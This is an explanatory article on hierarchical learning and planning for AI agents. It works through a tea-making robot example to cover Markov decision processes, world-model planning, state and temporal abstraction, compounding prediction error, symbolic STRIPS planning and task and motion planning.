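# Hierarchical learning for artificial general intelligence: combining low-level perception with long-horizon planning

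## Choosing the next movement and planning the whole task

Hierarchical learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how agents can learn from data to make decisions at several timescales. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a robot, a chess program or a thermostat. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) describes AI as mainly the work of designing the part of an agent that turns a stream of raw perceptual data into a stream of actions. In the physical world, an agent's decisions can cover very different lengths of time. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, that people move their muscles every few milliseconds while also deciding about lunch and thinking ahead in their careers.

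Suppose someone asks a robot to make tea in a kitchen it has never entered. The robot has an arm, a few cameras, and motors that accept a new command 50 times a second. If the job takes ten minutes, the robot sends 50 × 600 = 30,000 commands. A person could write the plan in about ten lines, each standing for about 3,000 commands on average: find the kettle, fill it, put it on its base, switch it on, find a cup, find the tea, put a bag in the cup, wait for the water to boil, pour, take out the bag.

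An agent's control level, or low level, turns current sensor data into the next movement. Its planning level, or high level, picks and orders the larger steps. A flat agent has no such division and does everything at one timescale.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. Time advances in ticks, each a fiftieth of a second for the tea robot. At each tick the world is in some state, described by facts such as the position and speed of the arm, the place of the kettle, and the amount of water in it. The agent takes an action, such as a small shift of the gripper. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The simplest reward for tea is 1 at the tick when a finished cup stands on the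 table and 0 at every other tick.

A policy is the rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each possible action. In a modern robot the policy is usually a neural network. The aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

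Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and reward at tick $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every tick of delay. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for $\pi^*$ by trial and error.

"Markov" refers to the assumption in $P$ that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A camera image does not meet that condition. For example, a closed lid hides the water level, so a robot that works from images needs some memory of what it saw before.

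The horizon is how many steps or how much time ahead a decision must take into account. The discount factor sets a soft limit on it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common value, and 50 ticks a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its weight, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. The cup of tea, 30,000 ticks away, has a weight with about 130 zeros after the decimal point. An engineer could raise $\gamma$ to roughly 0.99998, which would keep half the weight, but the learner would then have to work out which of 30,000 commands had earned the reward. If the robot counts time in plan steps instead of ticks, the task stays the same but the problem goes away, because a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$.

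### Planning with a learned model

A policy reacts to the current situation, but an agent can also look ahead if it can predict what its actions will do. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Many recent world models make these predictions in a latent space, the learned numerical representation in which a network encodes its observations. Their output is a list of numbers representing the next camera image, rather than the image itself.

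With such a model the robot can try out movements without making them. In the formulation that Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, use for robot arms, someone supplies a picture of the finished task, and the planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions whose predicted outcome lies closest to it:

$$a^*_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \left\| \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_g \right\|_1$$

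The encoded goal image is $z_g$, and $H$ is the planning horizon. The model computes the prediction $\hat{z}_{t+H}$ by running forward $H$ times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of $\hat{z}_{t+H}$ and $z_g$.

Model predictive control repeats this search as the agent acts. The agent plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first one or few, observes the world again, and replans. Control engineers used this method long before neural networks could provide the model.

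Nobody can list every possible sequence of arm movements, so planners usually search for a good one with the cross-entropy method. Researchers at Meta used it in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), where each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its fingers.

1. For every number in the action sequence, start with a bell curve centred on zero.
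2. Draw a batch of candidate sequences from those curves.
3. Run the world model forward on each candidate and measure how far the predicted result lies from the goal.
4. Keep the few candidates that come closest.
5. Re-centre each bell curve on the average of those few, and set its width to their spread.
6. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, take the centres of the curves as the plan.

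Suppose the kettle's handle is 8 cm to the right of the gripper, and only the gripper's sideways movement has to be chosen. The first batch of candidates scatters to both sides. The best of them might lie between 4 and 12 cm to the right, so most of the second batch falls in that range and most of the third in a narrower one, until the sampling distribution shrinks to a spike near 8 cm.

The loop still works with a fairly rough world model. In one reaching test, the movement that Meta's model scored best pointed the right way but was only about half as long as needed. A robot that looks again after every move can correct for this, and in the reaching trials the gripper always ended within 4 cm of its target.

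Speed is a harder limit. The Meta team drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, so choosing one action took 16 seconds on one graphics card. Each action corresponds to a quarter of a second in the training video, so ten minutes of tea-making would take 2,400 actions and more than ten hours of computing. Zholus and colleagues cut the time to several seconds for a multi-step plan by spreading the work of a model with 8 billion parameters over many graphics cards, but that is still not real time. The Meta system also relied on a conventional hand-built controller to turn each chosen movement into motor signals, so even this seemingly flat planner sat on top of a lower level of control.

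In those 16 seconds, the robot planned with a horizon of only one action. That is enough for a greedy task, in which the agent can reach the goal by moving closer to it at every step. Most of tea-making is non-greedy because the agent must first move away from the goal, as when it takes the kettle to the tap before putting it on its base. Picking up an object and putting it somewhere else is also non-greedy, so the Meta team gave the robot two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot aimed for the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the picture of the final goal for the last 4. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. Each extra picture is a subgoal, an intermediate state for the control level to reach. People chose the pictures and the number of steps for each, so they did the planning level's job.

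Zholus and colleagues removed the subgoals and supplied only the final image. Their largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The two groups used different trials and scoring, so the drop from 80% or 65% to 27% does not cleanly measure how much the subgoals helped, but it suggests that much of the earlier success depended on the subgoal images. Planning further ahead is the obvious substitute for them, but prediction errors and the number of candidate action sequences both grow with the planning horizon.

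### Two ways to leave out detail

A plan of ten lines is short because it omits nearly everything, and it does so in two separate ways.

Temporal abstraction treats a sequence of many small actions as one step. "Fill the kettle" might take 40 seconds and 2,000 commands, but a planner can use it as a single step if it can predict, at least roughly, when the step can start and what state it will end in. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) observed in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* that an action in an ordinary Markov decision process affects the state one tick later, and that the framework can't represent a course of action that lasts longer. They added such courses of action, calling them options. An option is a reusable behaviour with a rule for where it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when it ends. In their example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door,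 its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open.

State abstraction describes a situation with fewer details, so that many detailed situations count as one. For example, "the kettle is full and on its base" covers many arm positions, water levels and lighting conditions that make no difference to what should happen next. There is a body of theory on which details can safely be left out.

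A written plan both simplifies states and groups actions into longer steps, but either can occur alone. In *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, McGovern, Precup and colleagues deliberately kept every state as it was and changed only the timing of actions. They tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with a reward in one cell. The planner computed each cell's value by repeatedly passing over the whole grid. When the only steps were moves to a neighbouring cell, correct values spread outward by one cell per pass, and most of the grid still had its starting value of zero after two passes. When the planner could also use "go to that hallway" as a step, every cell had an accurate value after two passes.

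The tea robot is an example of the reverse. While it pours, its controller can ignore everything in the kitchen except the tilt of the kettle, the stream of water and the cup. This is a drastic state abstraction, but the controller still acts 50 times a second.

### Where the levels come from

Engineers can build this hierarchy by hand by listing skills, tuning a controller for each, and giving a planner a description of what each skill requires and achieves. A well-chosen hierarchy makes an agent's task much easier, and Klissarov and colleagues list faster exploration and faster learning among the benefits. But hand-built skills can fail in situations the engineers didn't anticipate, which are common in an unfamiliar kitchen. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that lacks the push and jiggle needed to open a stuck door.

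The open problem is to learn the hierarchy from experience. An agent would have to learn the control level, the planning level, and the interface between them, which could be a symbol, a sentence, an image, a path or a list of numbers that one level passes to the other. Each depends on the others. A planner cannot learn when to use "fill the kettle" until some controller can do it reasonably well, but a controller will not practise it until something identifies it as worth doing. Klissarov and colleagues add that researchers have not settled what makes a hierarchy good, and that a badly matched one can make an agent perform worse than it would with none.

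The best-known statement of the problem is in Russell's book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019), which estimates that a doctorate takes about a trillion actions if each motor command to a finger counts as one. People don't plan at that level. They combine large ready-made actions, such as applying for a visa or buying a plane ticket, so at any one time they need a plan of only a dozen or so steps. Language and culture pass these actions down and add new ones over time. In 1910 a plane journey took research, letters and negotiation with aviation pioneers, but people can now plan it as a single action.

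Russell says that existing algorithms can plan with a hierarchy if someone supplies it, keeping a concrete next movement ready while later steps stay vague. He calls a method for constructing the hierarchy "the main missing piece of the puzzle". He asks whether a robot that can only send currents to its motors could discover standing up. A trainer can easily teach a robot to stand by rewarding it for raising its head off the ground, but that reward already contains the trainer's concept of standing. Russell wants the robot to find out for itself that standing is useful as a starting point for walking, shaking hands and looking over a wall. He calls this ability "the most important step needed to reach human-level AI". He also thought that some new combination of existing ideas might produce it at any moment. In 2022 he still listed decision-making over long timescales among the areas that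 needed conceptual breakthroughs.

Large language models have since changed the problem in a way that Russell's account helps to explain. If the library of high-level actions is stored in language, a model trained on a great deal of text inherits much of it and will answer a request for tea with a sensible ten-line plan. But the text does not supply grounding, the link between a phrase like "fill the kettle" and what a particular robot arm can do at a particular tap. It also lacks the useful actions that, as Russell notes, have no name in any language because no person has discovered them.

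Five views on how to solve the problem have serious support. Symbolic planning represents the task in explicit logic, with named objects and actions, and leaves the movements to engineered or learned controllers. Hierarchical reinforcement learning tries to learn both the reusable behaviours and the policy that chooses among them from reward. A third approach, which owes much to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, stacks predictive models. In the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a long-horizon model's predictions serve as subgoals for a short-horizon one. Many robotics groups use a large reasoning model to direct a fast robot policy through words or some other signal. The fifth view is that researchers do not need to build in levels, because one general model with enough data and computing power will learn to handle short and long horizons together.

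## Why the two kinds of decision need different descriptions of the world

The robot needs details of the kitchen to choose its next movement, but a description that includes them is poorly suited to planning ten minutes of work. This is partly because search and prediction error both grow quickly with the number of steps. In addition, nobody can predict most of the details far ahead, and most make no difference to the plan.

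### The number of possible plans

If a planner has 10 choices at each step of a 60-step task, there are $10^{60}$ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about $10^{51}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

Now give the planner macro-actions. A macro-action is one planning-level action that stands for a chunk of small actions, in this case ten. If the planner again has 10 choices at a time, six macro-actions cover the task, and there are only $10^6$ plans to compare. The control level then has to fill in each macro-action, which means searching $10^{10}$ sequences of ten small steps, six times over:

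$$10^6 + 6 \times 10^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{10}$$

The same computer finishes in a minute because it solves the six stretches separately, so the sizes of the six searches add. A flat planner treats the stretches as one problem, so the sizes multiply, and $(10^{10})^6$ is $10^{60}$ again. With enough levels, the reduction can be even larger. Craig Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives a set of assumptions under which the search grows only in proportion to the length of the solution, instead of exponentially.

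The one-minute estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang analyze what happens when the stretches interact. If the planner has to solve two of the six together, the search for that pair grows from $2 \times 10^{10}$ sequences to $10^{20}$, and the one-minute job takes about 3,000 years. In tea-making, a grip that works well for lifting the kettle may leave the spout facing the wrong way for pouring, so the robot has to plan the grip and the pour together. The search grows just as steeply if one stretch needs 20 small steps instead of ten. Bacchus and Yang conclude that the most important feature of an abstraction is that it breaks a problem into smaller, independent parts.

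Sampling methods such as the cross-entropy method can find a decent plan after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities, but they still have to find a good value for every number in the plan. If each step is an arm movement described by seven numbers, a 60-step plan has 420 numbers.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

A planner that uses a learned world model also has to trust its predictions. Compounding error is the growth of small prediction mistakes when a model runs forward on its own output, and a short derivation gives its worst case. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $h$ steps. Suppose that a single prediction from a correct starting state is never off by more than $e$, and that the model enlarges any difference between two starting states by a factor of at most $L$. The error after the next step then has two parts, the old error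 enlarged by $L$ and a new mistake of at most $e$:

$$\varepsilon_{h+1} \le L\,\varepsilon_h + e \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

If $e = 0.01$ cm and $L = 1.05$, the model misplaces the gripper by at most 0.1 mm per tick. After ten ticks the error is at most 1.26 mm. After 60 ticks, which is just over a second for the tea robot, it can reach about 3.5 cm, enough to miss the kettle's handle.

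The amplification factor matters more than the size of each error. With $L = 1$ the errors add up to 0.6 cm after 60 ticks. With $L = 0.95$ earlier errors shrink, and the total never exceeds 0.2 cm however long the model runs. With $L = 1.2$ the error bound at 60 ticks is 28 metres, which is too large to help locate a gripper in a kitchen.

A second model that jumps ten ticks at a time needs only six predictions to cover the same stretch. Chaining ten small predictions gives a ten-tick forecast with an error of at most 0.126 cm, so the jumping model lowers the worst case only if its error per jump is smaller than that. If it is off by 0.05 cm per jump and amplifies old errors at the same overall rate, the error after six jumps is at most about 1.4 cm. With an error of 0.3 cm per jump, the limit rises to about 8.4 cm, and the robot would be better off with small steps.

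The control level can use a detailed model because it takes a new measurement after every few movements, which corrects the error that has built up in its predictions. When the planning level predicts a state ten minutes ahead, it has no measurements from the intervening time to correct the error.

The bound is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but measured performance still falls as the goal gets farther away. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports results for a flat planner on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner succeeded in 84% of trials when the goal was 25 steps away, 55% at 50 steps and 17% at 75. Prediction error and the size of the search both grow with distance, so these results don't show how much each contributed to the decline.

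### What a planner can forecast

Even a perfect model would not remove the problem, because the starting measurement is never exact. Suppose the robot knows the position of a drop of water only to within 0.001 cm, and the water's motion enlarges differences by 5% per tick. The uncertainty reaches 1 cm after 142 ticks, or 2.8 seconds. An instrument ten times as precise would extend this by 47 ticks, less than one second. To forecast the drop's position ten minutes ahead, the robot would need more than 600 successive tenfold improvements in its instruments.

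The time the kettle will take to boil is much easier to predict. Heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 °C takes about 335 kilojoules, which a 2-kilowatt kettle supplies in just under three minutes. A small error in the starting temperature shifts the prediction by a few seconds, and the error doesn't grow. In the error bound, the amplification factor for this quantity is at most 1.

A planner with a long horizon therefore does better if it tracks quantities like the water's temperature and ignores quantities like the position of a single drop. Coarse facts are often easier to predict than fine ones, but not always. The exact shape of the kettle's handle is a fine detail that will be the same next year. The robot may have no way to foresee whether somebody will take the last clean cup, even though that is a coarse fact. Some stacked predictive models try to learn which information to keep,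 with higher levels that drop fast-changing detail.

### Details that make no difference

A detail may be useless to a particular decision even if the robot could forecast it perfectly. To grasp a handle, the robot needs to know its position to within a few millimetres, but not whether there is milk in the fridge. The plan depends on whether the kettle is full and would stay the same if the handle were a few millimetres away.

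In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Dietterich compared hierarchical learners with and without a separate description of the world for each subtask. In his test, a taxi on a small grid must pick up a passenger at one of four places and deliver the passenger to another. He used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores an estimated value for every action in every state and corrects it after each step. A flat learner, with no subtasks, needed 3,000 stored values. Temporal abstraction alone, which divided the job into subtasks such as "get the passenger" and "drive to the red square" but let each one see the full state, raised the number to 14,000 and made learning slower. When each subtask ignored whatever had no effect on it, so that driving to the red square depended only on the taxi's position, the number fell to 632 and learning became much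 faster than flat Q-learning.

When is it safe to drop a detail? The strictest answer is bisimulation, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines with two conditions. An agent may merge states $s$ and $s'$ into one group if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(s_{t+1} \in C \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \in C \mid s_t = s',\, a_t = a)$$

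Two states can be grouped together when each action brings the same immediate reward from either state and leads to each group with the same probability. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a representation that records where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but omits the wallpaper.

Bisimulation keeps more than a planner needs, because it separates states that differ only in the consequences of an action no sensible agent would take. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise a classification they published in 2006, which lists five ways of merging states, each more permissive than the one before. The strictest, which they call model-irrelevance, is the same as bisimulation.

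| What merged states must have in common | Planning with the merged states | Q-learning with the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and next-group probabilities of every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| Value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Value of every action under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but the policy they give is optimal |
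| The best action only | Can go wrong | Can go wrong |

Merging states only because they share a best action, as in the last row, causes trouble when the agent plans, even though an agent that takes the best action everywhere behaves perfectly. Suppose the kitchen has two cupboards, one with tea and one empty, and the robot doesn't yet know what to do first. The best action in front of either cupboard is to open it. If the robot merges the two positions for that reason, going to the empty cupboard looks as good as going to the one with the tea. Requiring the same value as well as the same action stops the robot from merging them.

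Walsh and colleagues also show how much the weaker conditions can shrink the set of states. In their example, a state consists of a position on a grid, a colour and a counter. If the colour and the counter have 100 values each, every position comes in 10,000 versions. The counter never matters, so a description that keeps the value of every action needs only 100 versions of each position. The colour affects only the reward for an action that the best policy doesn't use, so a description that keeps just the best action and its value needs only one version.

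Rules that merge only exactly equivalent states rarely help in a real kitchen, because no two camera images are quite alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies rules that merge nearly equivalent states.

All five kinds of merging also assume that each action lasts one tick. The tea arrives sooner if the gripper starts 5 cm from the kettle than if it starts 50 cm away, so an agent that counts ticks cannot merge those two situations. It can treat "the kettle is full" as a single state, wherever the arm is, only when its actions are long. "Fill the kettle", for example, ends with a full kettle wherever the arm began. Dietterich calls such actions funnels, and notes that with a discount factor the merging is no longer exact, because the starting position still affects how long the action takes. *Value Preserving State-Action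 Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which a set of merged states and a set of options together preserve near-optimal behaviour.

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) proves that the planner can count time in longer units only if the agent moves between groups of states more slowly than it acts and rewards are sparse. Tea-making meets both conditions, since the kettle goes from empty to full once and the reward comes at the end. Balancing a tray fails the second condition if the agent gets a reward for every time step on which nothing slides off.

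### Timescales in the human cortex

Neuroscientists have found regions of the human brain that work at different timescales. For *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), Uri Hasson and colleagues scanned people watching silent films played forwards, backwards and in shuffled pieces. Early visual areas responded reliably to every version. Several higher areas responded reliably only to the film in its proper order, and their responses depended on about the previous 12 seconds of film in some areas and about the previous 36 in others. Hasson writes in *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context* that other laboratories have since found a similar ordering in monkeys and rodents. The size of the effect depends on the brain regions and methods studied. *Predicting neuronal dynamics with a delayed gain control model* reports time windows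 that lengthen by only about 30% from the first visual area to those just beyond the third.

These windows measure how much of the past affects a brain response in someone watching a film. Nobody in the scanner had to plan or act, so the data are not evidence that people plan in levels, and they tell us even less about machines. Brains may have this layout because neurons are slow or because wiring takes a lot of resources, and a network with no built-in levels might develop similar timescales in training.

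### Plans with no workable detailed version

If the two levels describe the world differently, something has to connect them, and a plan can fail because of a detail it ignores. Suppose a kitchen has a cup in the pantry and a mug on the dish rack. The planner's description records where things are but leaves out doors, so both options look equally good, and the planner picks the cup. The robot fills the kettle, boils the water, goes to the pantry and finds the door locked, with no key in the house. No sequence of arm movements can carry out this plan, so the robot must return to the planning level and choose the mug while the water cools.

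A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, the planner can expand every abstract solution into a detailed one without changing the abstract plan. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defined this property for planners that ignore some of the conditions an action needs. The tea kitchen lacks it, because a detailed solution exists using the mug, but the abstract plan that uses the cup has no workable expansion.

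One example is a robot that moves between rooms. Its abstract plans can safely ignore whether a door is open because the robot can always insert "open the door" where needed. They could also safely ignore locks if the robot could always reach the key and the inserted steps didn't change any fact the abstract plan relies on. But a one-armed robot carrying a full kettle into the pantry has to put the kettle down to turn the key, so "holding the kettle" is no longer true when the plan's next step begins.

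Adding locks to the planner's description would fix this problem, but the cup might also be dirty, cracked, or on a shelf beyond the arm's reach, and each added fact makes the search larger. Twenty extra yes-or-no facts multiply the number of possible states by about a million.

Bacchus and Yang call the property a strong requirement that is seldom met in practice, and they estimated how much extra search is needed without it. In their model each abstract plan has a probability $p$ of a workable expansion at the next level down, each plan has $B$ candidate expansions, and there are $n$ levels. When $p = 1$ the planner never backtracks. When $p$ is below $1/B$ the search also takes little work, since bad plans fail early, but $B$ is usually large, so such hierarchies are rare. In between, the work grows by a factor of roughly $(pB)^{n-1}$. With $B = 10$, $p = 0.5$ and four levels, that is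 125. This middle range takes the most work because many plans are bad and it is hard to discover which. In experiments with two existing planners, abstraction sped up the search only where most abstract plans had workable expansions, and sometimes slowed it down elsewhere.

They also found that a hierarchy usually does better if the risky details come early, so the tea robot should check the cup before boiling the water. They devised a test for the property as well. For every pair of abstract steps that could follow each other, a program looks for a short series of detailed actions that leads from one to the next without changing any abstract fact. If it finds one for every pair, the property holds. The test needs a full list of each action's conditions and effects, which an engineer can write for moving through rooms and doors but can hardly write for handling a wet teabag.

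When actions have uncertain results, an abstract step may succeed only some of the time. Cipollone and colleagues handle this by comparing the planner's estimate for a step with what some option can achieve from every point where the agent might enter a region. In one of their examples, the discount factor is 0.95, and an agent can enter a region either 11 or 21 steps from the next region. Its discounted chance of getting across is $0.95^{11} \approx 0.57$ from the near point and $0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$ from the far one. They allow the planner to overestimate by up to 0.09. The planner has a single estimate for the crossing, which must be at most 0.43 to stay within that limit for the far point and at least 0.57 to avoid underestimating the near one. No estimate can meet both conditions, so the problem is treating the region as one state.

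They prove that if every step meets the standard and the planner never underestimates what is possible, combining the options gives a near-optimal policy. The guarantee is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95 at both levels and three regions, it excludes no policy unless the permitted overestimate is below about 0.0008. The 0.09 in the example therefore illustrates the definition but doesn't guarantee good performance.

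The planner can also leave out details that the control level needs. In the robot-arm trials in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the two-level planner failed mainly because of near misses and misjudged depth, which suggests that its coarse subgoals had lost detail the gripper needed.

### Why learning both levels is circular

A robot that has to learn both levels needs skills to find out which details its planner can ignore, and a plan to find out which skills to practise, but it starts with neither. Cipollone and colleagues say the field's central open question is which sequence of small actions each abstract action should represent, and that any answer also requires a suitable state abstraction.

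Suppose the robot can grasp the kettle only when the handle points to the right. The planner's description must then include the handle's direction, and "turn the kettle round" is a useful subgoal. Once the robot learns to grasp the kettle from any side, the description can omit the handle's direction, and the subgoal wastes time. The right description of the kitchen therefore depends partly on the robot's skills.

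This circular dependence can also stop learning altogether. Suppose carrying water in the kettle works 20% of the time at first and would reach 95% with practice, while carrying it cup by cup already works 60% of the time. A planner that picks what works best today always chooses the cup, so the robot never practises with the kettle, and the kettle's success rate stays at 20%. A planner that experiments more will discover the kettle, but its results change as the skill improves, so its early experience becomes misleading.

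Theoretical work usually avoids the circle by taking one part of it as given. In Dietterich's taxi task, the programmer supplies the subtasks. Cipollone and colleagues' algorithm learns the options and can correct a planner that overestimates reward, but it cannot change the grouping of states it is given at the start. The oldest approach in robotics uses fixed, engineered skills, and some systems then build the planner's symbols from those skills.

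## Symbolic plans above engineered controllers

Between 1966 and 1972, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that drove between rooms and pushed boxes. Its planning level worked with facts such as "the box is in room 2", and its control level was a set of hand-written routines for driving and pushing. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) introduced the planning program, and many symbolic planners still describe actions in much the same way.

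### Plans made of facts

In the simplified form of STRIPS that later planners adopted, a state is a list of true facts, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action starts, and by the facts that the action adds to the list and deletes from it. For the tea robot, the operator for picking up an object x from a place p could be:

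```
Pick(x, p)
  preconditions:  HandEmpty, At(x, p)
  adds:           Holding(x)
  deletes:        HandEmpty, At(x, p)
```

Suppose the list contains HandEmpty, At(cup, shelf) and At(kettle, base). After Pick(cup, shelf), it contains Holding(cup) and At(kettle, base). A second operator, Place, does the opposite. If the goal is At(cup, table), the planner searches through the states it can reach with these operators and finds a two-step plan, Pick(cup, shelf) followed by Place(cup, table).

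The set of operators stays small even when the number of states is large. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) describes a kitchen that contains a robot, a pizza and a book. Five variables with 19 possible values between them produce 600 states, and every extra object multiplies that number. Five operators cover every state, because the operator parameter x can stand for any object.

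Symbolic planning is attractive mainly because its plans are easy to check and explain, and its operators can be reused. A short program can check a plan by confirming, in order, that each step's preconditions hold. The plan also gives a reason for every step. For example, the robot picked up the cup because Place requires Holding(cup). The same operators can be used for new goals without retraining, so a robot that can make tea can also clear the table once someone defines what a clear table means.

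Earl Sacerdoti's program ABSTRIPS (1974) turned such operators into a hierarchy by postponing some of their preconditions. It ranked the preconditions, from those that no action could change down to those that a few extra actions could easily satisfy. The program made a plan using only the critical preconditions, then brought in the next rank and inserted steps to satisfy it. The tea robot would first establish that the kettle needs water, and only later add a step to free its hand. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* shows that the method implicitly assumes that the postponed details are independent, and that it can slow a planner down when they are not, as when one hand must both hold a kettle and turn a key.

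### Brooks's objection and the layered reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this way of building robots was a mistake. In a robot like Shakey, information passes through five stages that perceive the scene, model it, make a plan, carry out the plan and drive the motors. If each stage is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 77% of the time. In 1986 Brooks proposed dividing the robot into layers by behaviour instead. The lowest layer steers away from obstacles, the next wanders, and the third heads for distant places. Each layer connects sensors to motors by itself and keeps working if the layers above it fail, and a higher layer can override a lower one.

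Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that the world is its own best model. It is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that looks often enough doesn't need an internal copy. He also thought that symbolic AI skipped the hard part, because a person had already decided that "cup" and "shelf" were the right categories to find in a camera's pixel values. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move about than to get from there to human reasoning, which Brooks took as a sign that perception and movement are the harder problems.

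He was right about perception. Shakey worked only in specially prepared rooms with large, plainly painted blocks, and turning images into reliable facts is still a weak point of symbolic systems. His other argument is weaker when the horizon is long. A one-armed robot can see through its camera that the kettle is empty. But to discover before acting that holding the cup will leave no hand free for the tap, it has to predict the result of picking up the cup.

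During the 1990s several robotics groups combined the two approaches in one machine, and in 1998 Erann Gat described their common three-layer design. A controller runs fast feedback loops between sensors and motors and stores almost nothing. A sequencer chooses which loop to run next and keeps track of what has happened. A deliberator does slow computations about the future, such as planning. In the tea robot, the controller would keep the kettle level, the sequencer would detect that the lid hadn't opened and try again, and the deliberator would work out whether there is time to fetch a cup before the water boils. All three layers run at once, so the arm can keep moving while the deliberator computes.

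This design addresses Brooks's complaint about speed, but people still choose the symbols. A logically correct plan may also be physically impossible for the arm to carry out.

### A cup behind a box

Shakey had no way to find another plan if the movements for its first one turned out to be impossible. Its designers in effect assumed downward refinement. Task and motion planning (TAMP) drops this assumption and searches for the sequence of actions together with the grasps, positions and paths that make each action possible.

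Suppose the tea robot has to put a cup on a tray. The cup is at the back of the worktop, with a cupboard just above it and a cereal box in front. One common type of TAMP program would work as follows.

1. A task planner ignores the geometry and proposes a plan skeleton: move to the cup, pick it up, carry it to the tray, put it down. The skeleton has blanks for the grasp, the arm positions, the paths and the cup's final position.
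2. A second program tries to fill the blanks. Say it samples 40 grasps. The 25 from above hit the cupboard, and the 15 from the front and sides hit the box.
3. The program looks for the smallest set of requirements that cannot be met together. If it leaves the box out of the model, a grasp from the front works. If it leaves out the tray or the kettle, every grasp still fails. It therefore records that the robot cannot pick up the cup while the box is in its present position.
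4. The task planner adds this to the preconditions of picking up the cup and searches again. The new skeleton picks up the box, puts it somewhere else, picks up the cup and puts it on the tray.
5. The second program fills the new blanks. The box's new position must be stable, leave room for the cup and be out of the arm's way.
6. When every blank has a value and every requirement holds, the robot starts to move.

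Much of the efficiency comes from the third step. If the program recorded only that the first skeleton had failed, the task planner might next propose filling the kettle and then picking up the cup, which would fail for the same reason. Recording the smaller fact about the box and the cup rules out every plan that would fail for that reason.

If a program tries forty grasps on a cup and all of them fail, the cup may still be within reach, because another grasp might work. Garrett and colleagues suggest treating such a failure as a provisional constraint, which the program withdraws if it finds a solution while searching in the background. They also explain that a position drawn at random from the space above a table has zero probability of resting exactly on the surface, so engineers write samplers that draw only resting positions. Other samplers produce grasps, or arm positions that match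 a given grasp.

Some planners instead sample many grasps and positions first, work out which combinations are possible, and then search for a plan among those. This works better when sampling takes little compute and most plan skeletons would fail.

### Planning only the next part in detail

In a long task, even a correct detailed plan soon goes out of date. The system in *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2011) therefore commits to an abstract plan, works out only the first step in detail, carries it out, and plans the next step from the resulting state. It forms abstract steps by postponing some preconditions, as ABSTRIPS does.

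In their main example, a robot has to wash object A and put it in a storage room. The top-level plan has two steps, washing and storing. To wash A, the system computes the space the arm will sweep through and finds object B in it, with object C blocking B. The robot moves C, then B, and then puts A in the washer. The system plans the storing step only after this, starting from A's actual position in the washer, which it never had to predict. Object D turns out to be in the way, so the robot puts A down, moves D and picks A up again.

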